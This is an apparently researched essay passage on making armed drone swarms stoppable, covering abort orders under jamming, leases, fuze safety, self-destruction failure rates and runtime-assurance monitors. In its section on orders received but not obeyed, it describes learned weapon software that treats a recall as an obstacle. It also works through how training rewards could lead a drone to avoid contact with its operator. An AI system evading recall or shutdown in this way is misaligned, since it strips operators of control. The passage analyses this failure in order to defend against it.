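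Swarm software may also reassign a stopped drone's targets to the others, as in the earlier case of Swarmer's two bombers. This is likely whenever the software cannot distinguish a drone that stopped on command from one that was destroyed.

Jiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Preserving Self-Healing in Partially Observable 3D UAV Swarm Networks*, use silence as evidence of failure. Surviving drones report which neighbours have disappeared. The ground station works inward from those reports, counting any silent neighbour of a failed drone as failed too, and the survivors move to reconnect the network. The paper is about communication networks, not weapons, and its simulations cover 8,000 broken-up swarms. It assumes that every survivor can still report to the ground. If jamming blocks those reports, the station could list armed drones as destroyed while they are still flying.

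Suppose 40 drones are attacking ten targets, four to each, when the operator calls off the whole attack. The order reaches all the drones assigned to six of the targets and one of the four assigned to a seventh, 25 in total. If the other 15 keep to their own targets, the abort spares six targets. If they count the 25 as lost and redistribute themselves, they can still attack all ten.

To prevent this, the stop order should cancel the targets as well as turn the drones away. A drone that obeys should signal that it has stopped on orders instead of going quiet. When two groups regain contact, a cancellation has to override any older target list, or the group that missed the order could restore the targets. None of these measures works while the groups are out of contact, so the software should also prevent a group that has lost its operator from taking on new targets. If the missing drones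 really had been shot down, that rule would prevent some attacks that would have succeeded.

### The two generals problem

Drones can confirm to the operator that they have stopped, but jamming can block these confirmations as well as the stop order. Suppose each of 40 drones has a 95% chance of receiving the order, and each confirmation has a 95% chance of reaching the operator. On average, 38 drones stop and the operator receives confirmations from 36 of them. Two of the four silent drones have also stopped, but the operator cannot tell which two.

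More messages would reduce the doubt but not remove it. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) analyses the best-known version of this difficulty, usually called the two generals problem. Two divisions of an army, each led by a general, are camped on hills above an enemy. They must attack together or not at all, and can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may catch. If no message gets through, neither general will attack.

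Suppose some plan for exchanging messages could ensure that the two generals attack together. Of all such plans, one must need the fewest deliveries. Under that plan, the general who sends the last message cannot tell whether it arrived, so he must attack either way. The other general must then attack even if he doesn't receive it, because otherwise the first would attack alone. The plan would therefore work without the last message, which contradicts the assumption that it needs the fewest deliveries. No such plan can exist, however many confirmations the generals exchange.

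Halpern and Moses express the result in terms of common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. To be certain of attacking together, generals need common knowledge of the attack, and they cannot gain it through messages that may go missing.

An abort requires less than this, because a drone can turn away as soon as it receives the order, whether or not the operator ever finds out. But the proof shows that designers should never make the drones wait until the whole swarm has agreed to stop. It also matters to an operator who has to decide, for example, whether medics can safely enter a building the swarm was attacking.

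A permission that expires gives the operator that assurance without a reply. Computer scientists call this a lease. Gray and Cheriton proposed it in *Leases* for computers that keep their own copies of shared files. Each computer may rely on its copy for a limited time, so lost messages can slow the system down but do not cause it to use outdated data.

Suppose a drone may attack only if the operator issued its latest permission within the past 10 seconds. To stop the attack, the operator stops issuing permissions. Clock errors could add up to one second, and a drone already too close to turn away when its permission ran out could take up to another four to strike. Fifteen seconds after issuing the last permission, the operator knows that every drone has either turned away or struck, even if none has replied.

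Under the heartbeat rule, an attack ends when the operator's permission expires without renewal, so jamming that blocks renewals can also end it. Waiting for permission to expire is slower than a stop order that gets through, so the operator should send the order and withhold renewal at the same time. The attack is guaranteed to end only if the drones' clocks work and their software enforces the deadline. Drones may relay the operator's permission, but they must not extend it or issue their own. Otherwise, a group that has lost contact with the operator could keep its own attack going.

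### Why each drone has to check the order

Flooding makes authentication more important, because a forged stop order that one drone accepts could spread to all the others. Each drone should therefore check that the order came from the operator instead of trusting the neighbour that relayed it.

If the operator signs the order digitally with a secret key, the drones need to carry only a public key, which can check signatures but not create them. Taking apart a captured drone would then not let the enemy forge an order, as it would if all the drones shared one secret key. The order also needs a mission number and a time, or the enemy could record a real stop order and replay it during the next attack.

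A common type of signature adds 512 bits to an order that is otherwise only a few bits long, which takes about a twentieth of a second to send at 10 kilobits per second. The delay is negligible, but jamming has more chances to damage a longer message, so the radio should add error correction. Permissions and heartbeats need the same signature check.

### Delay, bandwidth and intervening too early

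Even when messages get through, an operator may misjudge when to send them. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) asked 21 people to guide 40 simulated ground robots in searching a 100-by-100-metre area for 40 hidden targets. They could give the robots a direction, tell them to keep together or stop them. Each person did the task with no delay, with a 10-second delay each way, and with the same delay plus a display that predicted where the robots would be.

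Participants found an average of 19.86 targets without the delay and 16.71 with it. The predictive display raised the average with the delay to 18.86, which was not significantly different from the result without delay. But with only 21 participants, the study could easily have missed a small remaining loss. The robots moved at half a metre per second, so they covered 10 metres in the 20 seconds between a command and the first sight of its effect, while an attack drone would cover 800 metres in that time.

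The delay had one benefit. Participants who had to wait for results gave about 18 direction commands instead of 28, and their swarms stayed better connected, as measured by the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian. Every new command sent the robots off in slightly different directions, and they needed time to converge on a common one. Walker and colleagues call the value of leaving a swarm alone during this time "neglect benevolence". In Verbruggen's example, an operator breaks up a partly fragmented swarm further by repeatedly telling it to regroup.

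In a companion experiment, however, Nunnally, Walker and colleagues found that swarms stayed better connected when operators gave more commands (*Robotic Swarm Connectivity with Human Operation and Bandwidth Limitations*). Some of the 25 participants had learned to send the robots to points near the middle of the group, which pulled it together. What the operator orders and the state of the swarm at the time seem to matter more than the number of commands.

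That experiment mainly tested the effect of bandwidth. Participants guided 30 simulated robots in ten-minute trials and had to work out which of six regions contained each of six targets. At high bandwidth, every robot updated its position on the screen twice a second. At medium bandwidth, the screen showed the swarm's average position and direction, and how far the robots spread around those averages. At low bandwidth, only one robot could report at a time. Participants did as well at medium bandwidth as at high, but worse at low bandwidth, where they gave fewer commands and their swarms were less connected.

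An operator may be able to steer a swarm using only a summary of its state, but relying on that summary to confirm an abort is dangerous. If 38 of 40 drones have turned back, the average will look like that of a swarm flying home. The operator needs to see the two that have not turned back, and one bit per drone would be enough to report them.

In *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025), participants used a tablet to guide a swarm in a search and marked hazardous areas that the robots did not know about, while the researchers measured the participants' situational awareness. A similar test could measure how quickly operators spot drones that have not stopped. None of these three experiments involved calling off an attack.

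Neglect benevolence is a weak argument for delaying an abort. In the 2012 experiment the stop command switched off each robot's motors, so the robots did not have to coordinate. If each drone can turn away by itself, the operator should send the order at once. Waiting makes more sense for a recall, in which many drones have to cross each other's paths. The Melbourne show drones had no sensors to avoid collisions, and ATSB says that ordering the whole swarm to return would probably have caused several collisions. At a 500-drone show in Florida in December 2024, drones collided and one seriously injured a child. According to the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* by NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, the pilot then judged it safer to let the show continue than to pause it. The remaining drones finished and landed without further incident. An armed swarm would need separate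 escape routes, loaded before launch, so that its operator never has to weigh the risk of stopping against the risk of continuing.

### Orders received but not obeyed

A stop order can reach a drone's radio and still fail to change its course. The US Air Force found a fault of this kind in Golden Horde, a programme to develop bombs that coordinate with each other. On 15 December 2020, an F-16 released two modified glide bombs. The Air Force's research laboratory reports that the bombs made contact with each other and detected a GPS jammer. Using rules loaded before the flight, their software selected the two top-priority targets rather than the jammer. But because of an improper software load, the new guidance commands never reached the navigation system, and the bombs hit a "fail-safe target location" instead.

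Verbruggen (2021), in *Drone swarms*, describes the result as a failed mission in which the wrong target was bombed. Both accounts can be right, since the bombs missed their selected targets but hit the fallback point set for such a failure. A glide bomb cannot fly home, so diverting to a fallback point is about the closest it can get to an abort. This is harmless on a test range, but in combat its safety depends on how current the information is about who is at that point.

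The laboratory fixed the fault, and four bombs hit their assigned targets in February 2021. In the final test that May, a ground station ordered six bombs flying together to attack a new target, according to AFRL (2021). This shows that an outside order can redirect a group of weapons in flight, but an order to stop might follow a different path through the software. In the first test, the radios and target selection worked but the last connection was faulty, so testers should send real stop orders and check that the weapon changes course.

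*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes a "stop button problem", in which software that learns how to achieve an objective may treat a recall as an obstacle. In the paper's scenario, commanders recall a unit as a crisis calms down, but its software carries on because the order conflicts with its objective to "defend at all costs".

The scenario is invented, and the paper reports no test in which a weapon did this. But a drone could learn this behaviour without anything like a will to resist. Suppose developers train a drone in simulation, scoring 1 for a hit and 0 for a flight that ends in a recall. The simulated operator recalls one flight in five if the order can get through. If the drone would otherwise always hit, a route with good radio contact averages 0.8, while a route behind a ridge that blocks the radio scores 1. Training would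 favour the route behind the ridge, even though nobody told the drone to avoid orders.

Engineers usually propose keeping the stop function out of the learned software. A small, fixed program with its own receiver would check the order, cut the learned software off from the flight controls, steer the drone away and keep the warhead from arming. Engineers can test such a program far more thoroughly than a neural network. The Melbourne drones had simple versions of this safeguard. They shut down their motors if they stayed outside a set boundary, and the crew had a separate hand controller with a kill switch. An armed drone cannot safely cut its motors in mid-air, so the fixed program would need to be able to fly it.

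This works well when a drone receives an order it would otherwise ignore, but not when the learned software has already taken the drone behind the ridge, where no order arrives. The fixed program therefore also has to hold the expiring permission, so that losing contact ends the attack. If the training simulation includes the same rule, the route behind the ridge no longer scores higher.

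## Timers, self-deactivation and self-destruction

A drone that turns away from its target still carries a live warhead, whether it was ordered to turn away or its permission to attack expired. What happens next depends on the fuze, the device that sets off the explosive at the right moment and prevents it from going off at any other time.

### How a fuze arms a warhead

The main explosive in a warhead is hard to set off, so that soldiers can carry it safely. The fuze uses a small, more sensitive charge, the detonator, to set off a booster charge, which then sets off the main explosive. In a typical mechanical fuze, a slider holds the detonator out of line with the booster until the weapon is in flight. Many electronic fuzes use a less sensitive detonator that needs a sudden high-voltage pulse, and these fuzes stay safe until they charge the capacitor that supplies the pulse.

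The American standard for fuzes, MIL-STD-1316, allows arming only after the fuze has sensed physical conditions that occur during or after launch. *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (Janow, 2012) set out the rules then planned for the standard's latest revision, which NDIA's *Proving Fuze Safety* (2024) dates to 2017. At least two safety features must be independent of each other. High-voltage electronic fuzes also need three switches between the power source and the detonator. At least one must be dynamic, which normally means it passes energy only while it keeps opening and closing, so a switch stuck in one position cannot arm the weapon.

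Firing is easy for an artillery shell's fuze to detect, because hardly anything in storage or transport resembles the jolt and spin of being fired from a gun. A small drone takes off so gently that its fuze could fail to distinguish launch from rough handling. NDIA's *Fuze Safety Design Quiz*, a training presentation from an American defence-industry association, rejects a launch signal as an arming condition because it is an event, not something in the fuze's physical surroundings, so designers can't solve the problem by having the drone's computer signal the launch. Other NDIA slides add that velocity and acceleration do not count as two different conditions. The Emirati company EDGE has a fuze that builds a motion profile from acceleration, rotation and flight behaviour before it arms, according to a NextGen Defense report that follows the company's own description.

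### Disarming in flight

Many fuzes cannot disarm once they have armed. But NAVSEA Warfare Centers, part of the US Navy, have presented a resettable fuze in which nine actuators move the slider and its locks, and switches detect each part's position. It can arm and disarm again "if required by system". Disarming in flight is therefore technically possible, and the maker of the Rogue 1 loitering munition told Shephard Media that its operators can do this. Neither source gives a failure rate.

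An electronic fuze is disarmed by draining its capacitor. Northrop Grumman's *Electronic Fuzes Advance Modern Weapon Systems* claims that such a fuze without power is "as safe as the day it left the factory" and leaves no problem of unexploded ordnance. The claim about the fuze is reasonable if it is undamaged, but the claim about unexploded ordnance goes too far, because the warhead is still full of explosive and whoever finds it cannot see whether the capacitor is empty. *MIL-STD-1316E*, the previous revision of the US Department of Defense standard, required the firing energy to drain within 30 minutes of the end of the fuze's armed life or of a fault. Janow's slides replace that figure with a time "as short as practical", so a recovery team has to know the particular fuze to decide how long to wait.

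A disarm order travels over the same link as an abort order, so jamming blocks both. A designer can address this by making the fuze disarm when a continuing signal stops, just as an attack can depend on a permission that expires. However, a fault during a legitimate strike then produces a dud (a munition that should have exploded but did not).

### Blowing up or running down

Self-destruction means a built-in mechanism destroys the weapon. A timer, a command or a sensor that detects a fall can trigger the mechanism. Self-deactivation means the weapon becomes unable to explode because an essential component, usually a battery, runs out.

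| Method | Usual trigger | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Disarming | An order, or a permission that expires | A whole warhead, perhaps with a fuze that can arm again |
| Self-destruction in the air | A timer or a command | A blast in the air and falling debris |
| Self-destruction on the ground | A timer or a crash sensor | A blast and fragments wherever the drone came down |
| Self-deactivation | A battery or capacitor runs down | An unexploded warhead that its own fuze can no longer set off |

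Whether a drone can safely self-destruct in the air depends on who and what is below. If it explodes at a height of 500 metres while flying at 40 metres per second, its heavier parts take about 10 seconds to fall and can land up to 400 metres farther on. A blast on the ground happens in one place, but it may happen without anyone having checked who is there.

The American standard, MIL-STD-1316E, also protects the launch crew by requiring self-destruction to stay disabled until the weapon has launched and its arming delay has passed. A drone that crashes just after take-off therefore can't destroy itself.

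Self-destruct devices on improvised drones can depend on someone remembering to switch them on. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech* describes a Russian FPV drone with terminal guidance that came down in the Kherson region under Ukrainian jamming. The Ukrainians captured it intact because its operator had forgotten to set the board that should have blown it up when it fell.

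Self-deactivation is quieter than self-destruction but slower. A flight battery too weak to turn a propeller may still power a fuze. One remaining ampere-hour would run a fuze that draws 10 milliamps for about 100 hours. Some crews want the drone to stay dangerous for as long as possible. Trench Art's *Johnny Fuses Turn Tiny Drones Into Flying Mines* describes FPV drones that land beside a road with magnetic fuzes, which detonate when a vehicle passes or somebody moves the drone. A drone lying still with its motors off may therefore have been set as a mine.

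### Three treaty rules for weapons nobody controls

States have written rules for this problem since 1907, when naval mines were drifting into shipping lanes. Article 1 of Hague Convention VIII (US State Department text) forbids unanchored contact mines unless they are designed to become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them "ceases to control them". Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes when they miss.

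The time limit in this rule runs from the moment control ends, which makes it the closest precedent for a lost link. The rule assumes that somebody can identify that moment and that the weapon moves slowly. In a two-knot current, a loose mine drifts less than 4 kilometres in an hour, while a drone flying at 40 metres per second covers 144. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal history, finds that the treaty has never strictly applied in any war since 1907, though it influenced the customary law on sea mines.

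The United Nations' *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996) sets more exact limits for anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft deliver from a distance. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days of landing. Each mine also needs a back-up self-deactivation feature, so that "no more than one in one thousand activated mines" still works as a mine after 120 days. If 10% of the mines fail to self-destruct, the back-up may fail in only 1% of those, since 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Both periods start at landing because the drafters assumed that nobody controls a scattered mine after that.

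The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in 2008, bans weapons that scatter small explosive submunitions, or bomblets. Article 2(2)(c), reprinted in British law as *Definition of cluster munition and related terms* (2010), exempts a munition that meets all five of these conditions:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
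- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The exemption suits sensor-fuzed weapons such as Germany's SMArt 155, an artillery shell with two submunitions that search for a vehicle as they descend. No human can intervene once the shell is in the air, and the last two conditions deal with submunitions that find no target. Unlike the mine protocol, the article sets no deadline and no maximum failure rate. A failure rate would be difficult to prove anyway. According to *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007), each of these submunitions is so expensive that a statistically meaningful live-fire test would cost too much.

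### What happened to the M85

That study, published by the charity Norwegian People's Aid, is the best evidence on how a self-destruct device performs outside a test range. The M85 is a 292-gram Israeli bomblet, and artillery shells carry 49 of them. Many governments at the time regarded it as the most reliable design available. Arming the bomblet lights a slow-burning fuse, which should set it off 15 seconds later if it has not exploded on impact.

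The British army assumed a failure rate of 0.74% when it fired 102,802 of these bomblets in Iraq in 2003, which would have left about 760 duds. A bomb-disposal expert who worked there usually found two or three duds per shell and sometimes four. King and colleagues estimate from his account that 4,000 to 8,000 bomblets failed to explode.

In Norwegian tests in 2006, 104 of 9,408 bomblets failed, or 1.11%. The rate was low mainly because the bomblets landed on hard gravel, where the impact fuze nearly always works. The self-destruct device came into play only 35 times and worked 26 times. Without it, the failure rate would have been 1.38%, so the tests support self-destruction less than they seemed to.

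Israel fired M85s into southern Lebanon during its war with Hezbollah in the summer of 2006. King and colleagues found enough evidence at three sites to calculate failure rates:

| Site | Bomblets that landed | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBU 804 | At most 196 | At least 19 | At least 9.6% |
| CBU 805 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| CBU 601 Alpha | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

These sites could overstate the average, because clearance teams reported only places where they had found duds. But the researchers left out shells that failed to open properly, which accounted for another 43 duds at CBU 601 Alpha alone. Chris Clark, who ran the United Nations' clearance programme there, put the average at 6% or more in an interview with IPS. Even 6% is over five times the Norwegian test result.

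The self-destruct device had two weaknesses that a designer of drone warheads could easily repeat. It could work only if the bomblet had fully armed, and King and colleagues count at least 20 things that could prevent arming. It also shared a detonator with the impact fuze, so one bad detonator disabled both. About half of the duds they examined from normally opened shells were fully armed, so both systems had failed in those bomblets.

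The unarmed half were also dangerous, because tests showed that rough handling could finish arming a bomblet and set it off. Manufacturers have nevertheless counted only armed duds as dangerous, which makes the reported rate much lower. In an example from Norwegian People's Aid, 350 duds among 5,000 bomblets give a failure rate of 7%, but if only 35 of the duds are armed, the "dangerous dud rate" is 0.7%.

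The 10% failure rate does not apply directly to drones, because the M85 depends on the spin of an artillery shell and has very little room for a fuze. A drone can carry a larger fuze with circuits that the crew can check before launch. The number of duds also depends on how many munitions each weapon carries. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025), which reissued the study after Lithuania left the cluster convention, compares 500 missiles with one warhead each to 500 that carry 950 bomblets each. If 10% fail, the first group leaves 50 duds and the second 47,500. A drone with one warhead belongs with the first group, but 200 bomber drones with 25 small bombs each would drop 5,000 bombs and, at a 10% failure rate, leave 500 duds on the ground.

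### Two devices are not always better than one

Suppose that 200 drones fail to strike and each has a self-destruct device that fails 5% of the time. That leaves:

**200 × 0.05 = 10 live warheads**

If each drone has a second device that also fails 5% of the time, independently of the first, the expected number is:

**200 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.5**

There would still be about a 39% chance of at least one live warhead, but the improvement is twentyfold. That improvement holds only if the two devices fail independently. If both devices run off the same battery and the battery is dead, neither will fire. Janow calls this a common cause failure, in which two or more components fail because of a single cause.

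In the table below, each device considered alone still fails 5% of the time, but the proportion of those failures caused by the shared battery varies.

| Chance that the shared battery is dead | Expected live warheads from 200 drones |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 |
| 1% | 2.3 |
| 4% | 8.0 |
| 5% | 10 |

If all the failures come from a shared battery, the second device adds only weight. A separate battery helps, but a crash, cold or a bad production batch may still break both. A wrong timer setting copied to the whole swarm could disable every device at once.

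If a fuze needs power both to stay armed and to fire, a dead battery deactivates it. The 10 warheads in the bottom row could then not be set off by their own fuzes, though bomb-disposal teams would still have to treat them as live. If the drone has a mechanical fuze that stays armed without power, as the M85's does, a dead battery disables only the self-destruct devices, and a kick could still set off the warhead. The most useful second device therefore works differently from the first, as in the mine protocol, which backs up self-destruction with deactivation when a component such as the battery runs out.

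The 5% failure rate is also optimistic. The M85's self-destruct device failed in 9 of the 35 cases when it was needed, or 26%. At that rate, 200 drones with one device each would leave about 51 live warheads. With only 35 trials, the true failure rate could plausibly be from 14% to 42%.

### Unexploded drones in 2026

Attack drones came down with intact warheads in several countries this year. On 29 March a Ukrainian drone crashed near Kouvola in Finland, and the authorities destroyed its warhead in a controlled explosion, according to Reuters' *Ukrainian stray drone that fell in Finland carried a warhead, police say* (2026). DW identifies the drone as an AN-196, a long-range model also known as the Lyutyi. In April, Finnish police reported a similar drone in a forest at Iitti. AFP's *Drone, unexploded warhead crash in Finland* (2026) adds that Kyiv blamed Russian interference for sending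 the March drones off course. The warhead at Iitti had come off the drone and lay about a kilometre from the nearest settlement, according to Ukrinform's *Unexploded drone munition safely disposed of in Finland*.

A local resident in Estonia found a drone with its warhead in a field in June, according to 24 Канал, and a Russian drone found on the Polish coast in September was also carrying one (Militarnyi, *Russian Drone Found in Poland Was Equipped with Warhead*, 2026). The largest of these munitions was a home-made Ukrainian one in Russian hands. It weighed about 100 kilograms, roughly 70 of them explosive, and had failed to go off, according to a Russian sapper's account in *Сапер Лудик разминировал 100-килограммовый боеприпас с дрона ВСУ* (Кошеленко, 2026). At least four more stray drones entered Baltic airspace on one night in November (Sytas and Golubkova, *Baltic nations, Finland issue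 overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, 2026).

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases, because the reports don't count the drones that exploded as intended or those still undiscovered, and don't establish whether any of the drones had a self-destruct device. They do show that a large warhead can survive a crash far from its target and that the first person to reach it may be a passer-by. Self-destruction would not clearly have been better. It would probably have hurt nobody on the ground at Iitti, but if a timer had set off the warhead over Kouvola, the explosion could have been worse than a dud.

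### Setting the timer

A timer that is too short wastes the weapon, but setting it too long lets the drone attack after the circumstances that justified the launch have changed.

Suppose an observer reports military trucks parked in a field, and the commander judges that the report will stay accurate for 30 minutes. The report is 6 minutes old when the drone launches, which leaves 24 minutes. The field is 24 kilometres away. At 40 metres per second the drone gets there in 10 minutes, but against a headwind of 10 metres per second it needs a little over 13. A 12-minute timer would therefore work on a calm day but would expire before the drone arrived in that headwind. A 24-minute timer leaves between 10 and 14 minutes to find the trucks. If the commander lets the drone fly until its 50-minute battery is empty, it could attack up to 26 minutes after the report expired.

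For a target 50 kilometres away, the same headwind stretches the flight to almost 28 minutes, and no timer setting is long enough for the drone to arrive but short enough to expire before the target report is out of date. The commander then needs a more recent report or an operator who can still see the target.

The timer should run from the last time somebody checked the target, and losing the link should never extend it. If a 24-minute timer started when the link was lost, as under the Hague rule, and jamming cut the link 10 minutes into the flight, the drone could attack until minute 34.

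The attack deadline should also come before the self-destruction deadline. In the example, permission to attack could end at 24 minutes. The drone could then fly to an empty area chosen before launch and destroy itself there at 35 minutes, while it still has battery power to spare. If that fails, the fuze should lose power soon after the drone lands. An enemy who learned these settings could try to exploit them, for instance by jamming the drones until they destroyed themselves, but a drone with no deadline would stay dangerous for as long as its fuze worked.

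## Abort conditions set before launch

Before launch, a crew can load rules such as a deadline into a drone so that it breaks off an attack by itself. These abort conditions still work when jamming blocks every message, because the drone checks them with its own clock, sensors and software.

Manufacturers already advertise some preset abort conditions. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *A dream come true*, the Raptor, an attack drone from the Danish company Nordic Wing, destroys itself in the air if it cannot find its target, runs low on power, suffers a critical failure or loses its radio link for a long time. All four triggers concern the drone's ability to finish the attack, and none depends on who is near the target. To judge that, the company relies on a person who confirms the handover of each target.

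### What each condition needs

| Condition | What the drone needs to check it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Area limit | Its position and a stored boundary | A wrong position shifts the boundary |
| Time window | A clock | The situation changes before the window closes |
| Permitted target types | A camera and recognition software | The software confuses two types, or there are people beside the right one |
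| Protected places | Its position and a list of places | The list is out of date, or the position is wrong |
| Minimum recognition confidence | A score from the recognition software | The software gives a wrong answer a high score |
| Limit on the number of attacks | A counter, shared across the swarm | Groups that lose contact count separately |
| Civilians detected | A camera and software that recognises people | People are hidden, or too small in the picture |

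The time window is the most dependable of these abort conditions, because an ordinary quartz clock drifts by only a few hundredths of a second in 12 minutes.

Counting attacks is easy for one drone but harder for a swarm. If a commander allows 40 drones to make four attacks in total, and jamming splits the swarm into three groups that each count only their own attacks, the total could reach 12. The commander could instead authorize four specific drones before launch to make one attack each, but the enemy may shoot those four down.

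A list of permitted target types does not protect people next to a target. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators who examined the wreckage believe that AI chose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which cites The New York Times. Staples adds in *The AI drone that killed on its own* (2026) that developers had trained the software to recognise propane tanks and that the investigators found no antenna. If this is right, the drone was attacking a permitted type of target when it missed, and nobody could have called it off.

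A minimum confidence score is hard to interpret because the score is the software's own estimate. Pixel Magazine's *Start-up da NATO leva IA autónoma a drones de reconhecimento e ataque* (2026) describes a demonstration by the Swedish company Scaleout Systems in which the screen showed a type of military vehicle with an identification probability of 89%, and the drone then released its weapon automatically. If that score is accurate, about 11 of every 100 attacks released at 89% would hit the wrong kind of object. Developers can check the score against labelled pictures, but they learn little from this about scenes unlike those pictures. Software that was not trained on a particular tractor may classify it as the most similar vehicle in its training data and still give a high score.

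A threshold also becomes easier to pass the longer the drone looks at an object. According to Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), its software processes about 30 images a second, so in 10 seconds an object has 300 chances to score above the threshold once. Requiring ten high scores in a row would filter out flukes, but neighbouring images are so similar that the software will often repeat the same mistake.

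### An area limit without satellite navigation

A geofence is a stored boundary. It can mark a keep-in zone, such as the area approved for attacks, or a keep-out zone, such as the surroundings of a hospital. Crews can define either zone as a polygon, a rectangle of latitude and longitude, or a distance from a point, according to *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022).

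If jamming cuts off satellite navigation, a drone's estimate of its position may be wrong by up to 2% of the distance it has flown since then (an illustrative figure). After 20 kilometres, the error could be 400 metres. If the approved area is 2 kilometres square, software that ignores this error could let the drone attack something 400 metres outside the area while calculating that the target is inside. To prevent this, the software has to keep attacks at least 400 metres from every edge, which leaves a square of 1.2 kilometres on each side, or 36% of the original area. After 50 kilometres, the error could be 1 kilometre, and no permitted area is left.

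Keep-out zones have to grow by the same amount. A 200-metre circle around a hospital becomes a 600-metre circle after 20 kilometres, which covers nine times as much ground.

Spoofing is more dangerous, because the drone may not detect it. If false signals shift the drone's calculated position 1 kilometre to the west, the boundary it enforces moves 1 kilometre to the east, and half of the square in which it will attack lies outside the approved area. The software can compare the satellite position with inertial navigation and camera images, and withdraw permission to attack if they do not match. A slow shift is harder to detect because it can stay within the drift that the software allows for.

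The boundary also has to apply to the target's position, which the drone calculates from its own position and the camera image. Scaleout reports errors of 0.5% to 5% in single-image estimates during field tests. A weighted average over successive sightings came within 1 to 2 metres of the true position. Averaging cancels random errors but not an error in the drone's own position, because every sighting contains it.

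### A simple program that can overrule a complex one

In runtime assurance, a small, fixed program like the one proposed earlier for stop orders takes over when the complex software is about to breach a limit. In the usual arrangement, called Simplex, a primary controller flies the aircraft while a monitor checks for imminent breaches. Decision logic selects whether the aircraft receives commands from the primary controller or from a backup controller that performs a safe manoeuvre. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school of thought that concentrates verification on the monitor, the backup and the decision logic, because nobody can verify the primary controller to current standards.

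For a geofence, the cycle could run like this, many times a second:

1. The primary controller proposes a command, such as flying on towards a target.
2. The monitor calculates the path the drone would take if it started its backup manoeuvre now.
3. If that path stays inside the boundary with room to spare, the decision logic passes the proposed command on.
4. If the path would only just stay inside, the backup controller turns the drone away.
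5. Once the drone is clear, the primary controller can steer again, though permission to attack should return more slowly, as in Oktenli's rule.

How early the backup has to act depends on the turn. At a speed of 40 metres per second and a bank angle of 45 degrees, the radius of a level turn is:

**40² / (9.81 × tan 45°) ≈ 163 metres**

A drone flying straight at the boundary therefore has to start turning at least 163 metres before reaching it. The quarter turn takes 6.4 seconds, and a tailwind of 10 metres per second would carry the drone another 64 metres in that time.

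A full-size jet has flown with a system of this kind, as Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report. Their software, Guardrails, blends the two controllers instead of switching abruptly between them:

**command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βh)**

Here *h* is the smallest margin the aircraft would have from its limits during the backup manoeuvre, and β sets how sharply the backup's share of the command rises as that margin shrinks. With β at 0.5 and *h* in seconds, the backup supplies less than 1% of the command at 10 seconds, 37% at 2 seconds and all of it at zero.

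In September 2024 the team tested Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, at Edwards Air Force Base. Over five flights, a pilot pushed against limits on altitude, position and g-force, sometimes deliberately trying to break them. Guardrails passed all 14 tests, although the measured g-force overshot its limit by fractions of a g because the aircraft responds slightly late. In earlier trials, a quadcopter stopped from more than 100 kilometres per hour without crossing a virtual wall. These results are good evidence that such a monitor can enforce a flight limit, but on the jet it supervised a human pilot instead of an AI, and its model of the aircraft left out wind.

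Groups of aircraft are harder to protect than single aircraft. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that checks the backup controller's commands during operation, so engineers do not have to verify the controller in advance. In one case study, neural networks prevented collisions among simulated F-16s despite occasionally issuing unsafe commands.

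After an override, the drone needs somewhere to go. The VISTA can hand control to a safety pilot on board, but a drone that has lost its link has nobody to take over. *DesCert* (2022) describes rally points that crews load into a small civilian drone. In an emergency, the drone can fly to the nearest one, circle and land. An armed drone would need rally points well away from people.

A verified monitor can still enforce the wrong boundary. Guardrails calculates the distance to a geofence from the aircraft's own position, so a false position would make that distance wrong. Engineers can verify a simple monitor that compares a position with a line or the time with a deadline, but one that detects civilians needs its own neural network, which brings back the problem that runtime assurance was supposed to solve.

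Most research on runtime assurance deals with the safety of the vehicle itself, such as avoiding collisions, according to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026). The paper extends runtime assurance to a car's whole journey. Before the car accepts a high-level command, the software checks that the car can still reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and stay within its remaining budget. A similar check could establish whether an armed drone can circle the target once more and still reach its ditching site.

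### Commander's intent for a drone that is cut off

A drone that is no longer allowed to attack can still do something useful. Matthew Corbett, a lieutenant colonel at the Army Cyber Institute, proposes in an article for the Modern War Institute that crews load drones with a version of commander's intent. In the US Army, this is a statement of the result a commander wants and the key tasks needed to achieve it, which lets subordinates carry on when they lose contact. Corbett focuses on the key tasks because they are the easiest part to turn into instructions for a machine.

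In his example, a unit launches drones to look for enemy systems on a ranked list, and jamming soon cuts the drones off. Each one reverts to its loaded tasks. It visits the search areas in order, compares its camera images with the list and estimates the coordinates of any match. Then it flies back towards its operator until the link returns, reports the target and receives new tasks. Some drones may carry weapons, but they don't need to use them.

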